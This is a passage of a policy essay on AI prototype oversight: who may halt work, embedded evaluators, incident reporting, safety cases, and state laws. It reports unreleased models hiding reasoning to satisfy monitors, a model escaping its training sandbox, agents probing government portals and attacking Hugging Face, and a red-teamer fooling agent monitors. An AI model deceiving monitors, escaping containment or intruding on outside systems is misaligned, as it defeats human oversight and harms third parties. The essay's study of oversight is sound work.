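The people who built a prototype usually know it better than outsiders do. They have watched the failed runs, know which barriers are temporary, and can repeat a test the same afternoon. An official with the power to stop the work would have to start by asking them what to look for.

The builders also gain if the work continues, because a stopped prototype earns nothing and a rival may finish first. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the biggest initial public offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Bad news about its newest models that month would have cost the company a lot of money.

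Twice in 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public account of its risks with internal material and found the account inadequate. In February Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. In November METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, as KSL reports. Neither finding shows that the risk was high or that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Both findings are public only because Anthropic gave METR access, so a company that allows no outside review can look better than one that does.

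Companies sometimes pause work even when they have an interest in continuing. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

Not all employees share their employer's view either. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that AI developers sincerely fear the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

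Largely unnamed people made more specific claims. Sources in the Axios report of 24 November about powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI said that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some insiders wanted new training to stop, and that employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety.

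OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". According to Business Today, it had also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, to strengthen security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier.

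Coxon and Hubinger's statements under their own names leave little doubt that some researchers are frightened, but the statements don't confirm what the unnamed sources said about particular models. To check whether a prototype hid its reasoning, an outsider would need its transcripts, which the company has.

### Who may stop the work

At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. OpenAI says its staff may take these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and that the board of its non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, may oversee them through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not promise that either body will see every case, so a search algorithm that looked like a routine research tool might never reach them.

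These bodies can act only on the information they receive. OpenAI's leaders let testing resume in July without knowing what another team had seen in May, and a committee with the same information would probably have let it resume too.

OpenAI also writes the rules that its reviewers apply. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The changes it described would strengthen monitoring and introduce safeguards earlier, but the company could also loosen its rules when they start to constrain it.

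Stix and colleagues want to divide oversight between a team of employees and a separate board. The team would test a new system before anyone used it for practical work, put technical restrictions in place and report the results. The board would then decide whether the company could use the system and, if so, write a policy on who may use it and for what purpose. For example, security researchers might get full access and sales staff none. The policy would also cover other AI systems that use the new one. Afterwards the board could read usage logs, audit who has access, and have the software lock out anyone who broke the rules.

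For a self-improving search, such a policy could specify who may start a run, how much computing power it may use, and which code it may change. It could also require two people to approve any change to the scoring program, similar to the two-person controls for nuclear weapons that Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing.

The board could consist of outside experts or, once a system matters to national security, of government officials. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. But the company would appoint the experts, and Stix and colleagues concede that much depends on who can disband or overrule the board. They cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

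The proposal would also come slightly too late for a prototype. The board decides before internal deployment, using the results of tests that staff have already run, and the July escape happened during a test. A company that adopted the plan would need another decision before the first run. The board would have less evidence at that point, so it might have to focus on whether the containment was good enough for a system whose abilities nobody had measured.

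### Who may see the evidence

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that small rogue deployments inside AI companies were plausible. The report shows how much outsiders can learn when companies give them access.

Some of the evidence came from an experiment that METR could not have run from outside. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes, the nearest equivalent to a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee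 reported in October on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also uncovered new weaknesses.

METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to look for misaligned AI than assessing each model at its release. This would suit prototypes, because assessments at release don't cover systems that the company never releases.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged a more permanent arrangement in which independent evaluators would work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff, so they might see a prototype on the day it first ran. Anthropic describes their job as assessing, verifying and reporting, and says that it remains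 responsible for the safety of its models. Anthropic would therefore presumably keep the power to stop the work.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work and that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

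On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, so a harsh finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. However, Accenture knows how businesses use AI and can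 probably supply far more people than a small non-profit.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In such a small field, it may be hard to find competent evaluators whom nobody could accuse of ties to one of the companies.

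#### A weaker promise, and the terms that followed

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company could keep its promise to work with an evaluator without letting any outsider see a prototype the way its employees can.

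That difference became important in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman had promised.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning of a model that tried to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions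 affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

These terms are better than silence, because readers will at least know that something is missing. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for also choosing which employees Apollo can speak to. An assessor who never meets the engineer with doubts about a prototype won't know what to ask OpenAI to confirm. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but this objection is based on terms that Apollo itself announced. Goodfire will help to debug undesired behaviour as well as monitor training, so it could end up assessing its own repairs.

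Employees also have to feel able to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". It's impossible to judge the dismissals without knowing what information was shared, but whatever the reason for them, other employees may now be more reluctant to tell an evaluator about a worrying test.

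The companies and evaluators have also argued over what evaluators can publish. On 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. If that applies to Accenture, Anthropic can veto the reports of the evaluator it pays. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

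Better access would not solve every oversight problem, because evaluators can receive more material than they can reliably analyze. Mother Jones reports that Wijk and colleagues had so much material from the July incident that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident. A search that produces thousands of candidate programs would create the same problem for its evaluators.

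### Who is told when something goes wrong

An outside organisation can't protect itself from a prototype it has never heard of. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. One incident, in June, involved an online portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. OpenAI discovered the incident in August and told the government on 10 September.

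Even on the most favourable reading of those dates, ten weeks passed between the incident and the warning. For at least a month of that time, OpenAI didn't know about the incident. Better monitoring might have shortened this part of the delay, but a duty to report could not have, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. After the discovery, between 10 and 40 days passed before the government heard, and that part of the delay depended on a decision by people who already knew.

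OpenAI may have had good reasons to investigate before it spoke. A premature warning could have been wrong about which systems its agents had reached, and the dates alone don't show what the company was doing in the meantime. But a useful first warning can be short, and the company can send the full explanation later. If the people who run a portal know roughly when an agent visited and from which addresses, they can search their own logs, which the company can't see, and may find out sooner than the company whether anything is missing.

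Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell governments about a powerful system before anything goes wrong. Before deploying it internally, the company would give selected agencies a system card, which describes what the system can do and how the company has tested it. It might also share a safety case and the policy on who may use the system. The company and government would write an emergency plan together, which an agency would hold. Any event that undermined a claim in the safety case would count as an incident and trigger the plan. For example, if a safety case for the truck search claimed that candidates could not reach the internet, a single connection would count, even if it did no damage. Employees could report concerns through an anonymous channel run by an independent third party.

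An agency with this information would know whom to call, and might connect an unexplained intrusion with a prototype it had already heard about. But these requirements would apply only to systems that met certain trigger conditions. A search that seemed too weak to qualify could still reach someone else's computer. A simpler rule should therefore also require a company to tell the owner promptly if any prototype gets into someone else's system.

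### What secrecy protects

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. Stix and colleagues themselves would give the public only minimal information about internal systems, partly to avoid encouraging a race. A description of a working self-improving search could save a rival months of work, and a list of weak points in its containment would help someone steal it.

Evaluators can also be attacked, so every organisation that holds details of a prototype adds to the risk of theft. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

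METR's study of Anthropic's progress shows how secrecy can make an outside review harder for the public to check. From August to October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

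Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also suits a company protecting a commercial secret. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence it justifies.

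The conflict is less severe than it looks, because different people need different information:

| Who needs to know | What they need | What a leak could give away |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation the prototype has reached | Times, addresses and accounts involved | Very little about how the prototype works |
| A government agency | Abilities, test results, safeguards and who may use the system | Weak points in the safeguards |
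| An outside evaluator | Transcripts, code and training records | The method itself |
| The public | Who oversees such systems, what incidents have occurred, and whether evaluators disagree with the company | Some idea of how far ahead the company is |

A company that fears helping its rivals has a good reason to control who sees the code, but that fear is a poor reason to delay telling a hospital or a government department that an agent has been in its systems. Victims of an intrusion need information sooner than anyone else, and the information they need is the least sensitive.

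When a search discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, the candidate program that exploits the flaw is both evidence of the danger and a tool that attackers could use. Security researchers usually report such flaws privately to the software's maker and publish the details after the flaw is fixed. A laboratory could do the same without describing the search that found the flaw, though it would have to contact the maker while the prototype was still secret.

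## Other starting points: before training, at release, or at every stage

Reporting an intrusion promptly limits the damage after a prototype has caused trouble. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would start safety measures before a prototype exists. Ordinary product testing starts much later, when customers are about to get access. OpenAI now describes a scheme with different measures for each stage of a model's life.

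### Preparing before the final training run

A company can do much of its safety work before it has a finished model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) separates this work from the tasks that require one. Before the final training run, a company can work out how harm might happen, decide how much risk it will accept, and choose the measurements that would signal danger. It can also use scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its abilities, to predict which safeguards it will need. The remaining work, between training and release, is to take the measurements and have testers look for dangers that nobody predicted.

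The main benefit of building safeguards during training is less delay. Suppose training takes four months and building the safeguards takes three. A company that builds them during training loses no time. If it waits until tests show that the finished model is dangerous, it has to hold the model back for three months. Building early wastes the engineers' work if the model turns out to be harmless, but it may still be worth the risk. If the delay would cost ten times as much as the engineering, building early is cheaper on average when the chance of needing the safeguards exceeds 1 in 11.

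Adding safeguards late delayed work at OpenAI in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of jobs involving the company's Astra models had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

Campos and colleagues start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. One of their examples is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of how well its safeguards work. Suppose a laboratory accepts an average of one break-in to an outside computer per thousand years of running its search. The measure of danger is how often candidate programs try to get out, and the measure of control is the share of attempts that isolation stops. The laboratory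 then needs

attempts per year × (1 − share stopped) ≤ 0.001

To keep break-ins to an average of 0.001 a year, isolation must stop 99.9% of attempts if there is one attempt a year, and 99.999% if there are a hundred. If the best available isolation stops only 99.9%, a hundred attempts would produce an average of 0.1 break-ins a year, a hundred times the limit. Campos and colleagues would then halt development until the controls were good enough. They add that companies have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice a company may have to limit what its system can do. In this example, the laboratory might run a hundredth as many candidates.

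The laboratory needs a running system only to determine the number of attempts. It can set the tolerance and the formula while the search is still being designed, and has good reason to, because nobody yet knows which limit would be inconvenient.

Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the US standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. As of February 2025, the researchers knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set its own tolerance.

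### Designing a search that people take part in

A company could also decide at the design stage not to build a system that improves itself without people. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose "co-improvement", in which people build the first system and then work with it on each further improvement. They would measure how well models collaborate with researchers at every step, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and train the models to collaborate better. They argue that this would be faster and safer than full automation, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things.

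Weston and Foerster class AlphaEvolve as a system that modifies algorithms, and they list the safety, correctness and interpretability of such modifications as unsolved problems. They want research on collaboration to be under way now, "not added on later when systems are fully deployed and it is too late". Their case for starting early is plausible for a search algorithm, because engineers can easily require human approval for changes to the search procedure when they first write it, while adding that step later means slowing down a tool that colleagues already depend on.

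No experiment supports the proposal, however. If collaboration proves slower, competing companies will be tempted to leave people out. People also can't check everything. Klarna's search produced close to 300 candidate programs a day, and reading each for five minutes would take about 25 hours. The designers would have to reserve human attention for the scoring program and changes to the search procedure.

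Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, so their design would not remove the need for containment.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models escaped its offline environment during training, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to document this before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

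Ideally, the document would be a safety case. This is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to begin or continue. It has a main claim, narrower claims that together support it, and evidence for each. The truck firm's main claim might be that a week-long run of its search will not harm anyone outside the firm. The rest could look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
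|---|---|---|
| Candidates cannot reach other computers | The machine has no network connection, and an engineer tried to make one from inside | Someone plugs in a cable to copy the results |
| Candidates cannot change their own scores | The scoring program runs on a separate machine, and attempts to alter it failed | An update moves the scoring program into code the search can edit |
| Staff can stop a run | The engineer on duty cut the power within a minute in a drill | The firm starts running the search at night with nobody on duty |

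Laying the argument out this way lets an outside evaluator challenge one claim at a time. The firm can also see which evidence to renew after a change. For example, if the firm moves the scoring program, it has to repeat the second test but not the drill.

OpenAI's own guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports several specific recommendations:

- Developers should clean up the training data and adjust the scoring so that a model earns no reward for exploiting flaws in its tasks.
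- Automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that evades monitoring.
- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which they will not proceed.
- They should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, after checking that this is safe.
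- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
- An alert should be able to pause a run automatically as well as call a member of staff.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover internal deployment or release. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because models behave in new ways at each level of ability.

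This proposal doesn't really start before training either. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a model already exists, and some of the evidence comes from attacks by that model. The equivalent for a search algorithm would be to run a hundred candidates in the strictest isolation and use the results to argue for running ten thousand.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Safety measures can begin before pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

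Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes what Anthropic did while it delayed pretraining its next model. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow, and began requiring tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models. It is also reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. Smaller research projects have continued, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

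Improving security first is sensible because nobody can undo a theft of the model's weights, and protecting them doesn't require forecasting what the model will be able to do.

Outsiders can do little to check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. But it also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure is fairly good evidence that Anthropic moved the date, but it doesn't show how much safer the weights will be by January.

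### What nobody can know in advance

Anyone who starts safety work before training has to plan for a system that can't be tested because it doesn't exist yet. Campos and colleagues give an example of what such planning can miss. A developer might assume that a model can help make a biological weapon only if it learned the relevant facts in training. Once models could read long documents during use, they could learn those facts from the documents, and the developer would have to revise its analysis.

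Tests designed in advance can also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that a test environment may seem realistic to one generation of models and obviously artificial to the next.

The most important claims may be impossible to check before a working model exists. According to thezvi, Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will cover, among other things, whether strong tests and attacks bring out subversive behaviour, and whether models have attempted any during internal use. Answering those questions requires a model to test and a record of what it did for employees.

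The reply is that a laboratory can take many useful measures without knowing how capable the search will be. It can restrict access to the code, separate the scoring program from the search, and decide who may stop a run. For measures that do depend on capability, it can make a conditional plan, such as requiring stronger isolation if a trial run produces more than one escape attempt. The plan might be wrong, but correcting it before anything has run takes little more than a meeting. The design stage is therefore a good time to choose the system's structure and protect it from theft, but too early to conclude that the system is harmless.

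### The case for starting at release

Hardly anyone now seems to argue outright that safety measures should begin only at release, but there is a reasonable case for it. Most prototypes never become products. If one in twenty reaches customers, testing every prototype to the standard of a finished product costs twenty times as much as testing only those that are released. Customers also use products in ways that developers never imagined, so a company that writes detailed rules beforehand may guard against the wrong thing, as with OpenAI's fears about GPT-2.

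The closest thing to a recent defence is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about the internal model whose misbehaviour was discovered only in monitored use. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment on long tasks, and add monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, which means making a system available in steps and learning from each.

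OpenAI's December post gives another reason to learn from real use. In a study it describes, models that often reason about the test they are in respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and not only safer. The tests were still informative, because models that did better in them tended to do better in real use. But a company that relied on tests alone could hold back a model needlessly.

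These are good arguments for learning from use, but they don't justify leaving a system unprotected until release. The trial in the July post was internal, and OpenAI was already monitoring it. The company published that post on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face was not a customer, so METR's objection to relying on pre-release tests applies. By August, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

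Companies can also get some of the information that release provides without releasing anything. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), a short news digest, describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to see how it would respond. In programming tasks, the method simulates tool use, so the model takes no real actions. According to the digest, this improved OpenAI's estimates of risk and made models less likely to realise they were being tested. However, the method needs records from earlier products, which the first search algorithm of a new kind doesn't have.

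A defender of release could take a narrower position. If a search can't affect anyone until it has customers, because it runs on a disconnected computer and produces only loading rules, outsiders don't need protection until release. Release is also the natural time to add measures that help customers or guard against misuse by them, such as clear instructions and filters for malicious requests. Such filters would be of little use in a laboratory where three engineers run the search.

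### OpenAI's scheme for every stage

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out its safety measures for the whole life of a model. It names four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring. The company relies on different layers as a model passes its safety reviews and gets wider access.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
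| Research | Sandboxes and virtual machines without live internet access | Containment, backed by monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls built into the surrounding systems, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

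IT之家 reports that during internal deployment OpenAI watches especially for attempts to bypass security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. Its system for quickly stopping research jobs is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not written its own off switch.

The emphasis changes because employees can't use a model to repair the company's code if the model can't reach the code. The earlier example, in which isolation stops 99 out of 100 escape attempts and 1 in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed, shows how much more alignment must then do. If a model in research attempts to escape in 1 run in 100, then 1 run in 100,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. Suppose the company then opens the sandbox so that staff can use the model, and the sandbox stops only half of the attempts. To keep the same overall risk, the model must attempt to escape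 in no more than 1 run in 5,000, which is fifty times less often than before.

Reviewers between the two stages would need evidence of that improvement. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, the company would need about 15,000 runs without an attempt. Even then, the model might behave differently in real work. The review can only be as good as the evidence from the research stage, so reviewers would have little to examine if the company had kept poor records of its prototypes.

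A search algorithm may never need to leave its sandbox, because the company can use its results without deploying the algorithm itself. For example, Google's data centres run a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, not AlphaEvolve itself. A company would then have to review each result before putting it into service, and review the search algorithm whenever it gets more access.

A scheme like this is difficult mainly because self-improving systems don't move neatly from one stage to the next. If a search rewrites its own procedure during internal deployment, the new version has never been through the research stage. Sending every new version back to the beginning would solve the problem but could make the search useless, so a company would have to reserve this for the most important changes, as Gong and colleagues suggest for their strictest checks.

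Anthropic is testing another pause that is more directly relevant to self-improvement. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News explains that this gives researchers time to study the new model, which can still be used for safety and security work during the wait if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. The pause also would not slow a search algorithm that changes its own code several times a day while using the same language model.

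Measures at every stage can also become a formality. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, which is not a promise that it will. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk assessments at the start of training, internal use and release, but worries that a company could easily write a report that satisfied the requirement without revealing much. Deciding beforehand what evidence would stop a model from advancing would help, because a missing test is easier to notice than a vague one.

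### What these measures have cost

The companies have described their costs mostly in lost time and extra computing power:

| Measure | Cost | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August 2026 | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September 2026 | 11 days, according to IT之家 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
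| Anthropic's delay from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | About 20% more computing power, on average | The running of models that it monitors |

The two OpenAI pauses come to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, but they did not stop the same work. The August figure leaves out some of the delay, because OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August and did not restart until 28 August. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new security standards also took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research.

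Monitoring slows work less than a pause does, but the slowdown never ends. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If a ten-week training run consisted entirely of monitored activity and the company had no spare computers, a 20% overhead would extend it to twelve weeks, so every such run would lose as much time as the whole August pause.

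Most runs would lose less, because the 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. A search algorithm may spend most of its computing power on scoring. If its language model accounts for a tenth of the total, monitoring the model at OpenAI's rate would add about 2% to that total. Monitoring the candidate programs as they run would take more computing, but a laboratory could probably spare it for many prototypes that didn't justify a pause.

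### Whether one company can pay for them alone

So far, large companies have coped well with short delays. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after its second pause. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, despite postponing pretraining of their successor. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that news outlets reported the delay, though index fund purchases may explain the rise.

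A delay of a few weeks still matters in this industry. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the setbacks to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches as "costly delays". Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and soon fell to about $1.3 trillion, and its new shareholders may not accept repeated delays. A smaller company with one product and little cash would find a six-week delay harder to withstand, but it would also be less likely to have a prototype that needed one.

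In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful companies can put pressure on the others. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Such pressure could plausibly spread a practice that takes little effort, such as keeping unalterable records, but it's less clear that it could persuade a rival to stop training for six weeks. The evidence is also Amodei's own account of his company's influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) had warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and he does not think anyone should rely on companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

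OpenAI has reached a similar view. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, describes its 30 November proposal that leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The proposal is partly meant to keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. OpenAI says its own September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That could be true even though OpenAI also has an interest in slowing its rivals.

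How much cooperation is necessary depends on how long safety work would take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks even a slowdown by every American company would probably not be enough without an international agreement. If he is right, no company could gain enough time by itself, whatever stage its safety measures began at. But a laboratory can keep its scoring program on a separate machine, or disconnect a prototype that doesn't need the internet, without an agreement with China.

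## When legal duties begin, for AI and for other hazardous research

A laboratory that isolates its prototype by choice can stop whenever isolation becomes inconvenient. A law removes that freedom only once its duties begin. In AI law, duties can begin when a company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Lawmakers wrote the main statutes for large models and the companies that train them, so these laws affect a self-improving search mostly through the language model that writes its candidates.

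### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not it releases the model. The company must explain in the framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, contrasts this express mention of internal use with the European law, which does not mention it. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, every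 three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on that model.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company writes its own framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But no official has to approve a training run or a prototype, and the state can't use the act to halt a run whose containment looks poor.

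Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. An incident without casualties can still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report a similar attack would probably depend on how a court read the deception provision.

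New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. One important difference is that New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

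A small difference in the definition of "deploy" can decide whether a duty applies to a prototype. California defines the word as making a model available to third parties, so a duty tied to deployment does not apply to a system that stays in the laboratory. Whether Illinois' SB 315 covers an unreleased prototype depends on whether its duties begin with the developer's own use and whether a reportable incident can occur before release.

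### The EU AI Act

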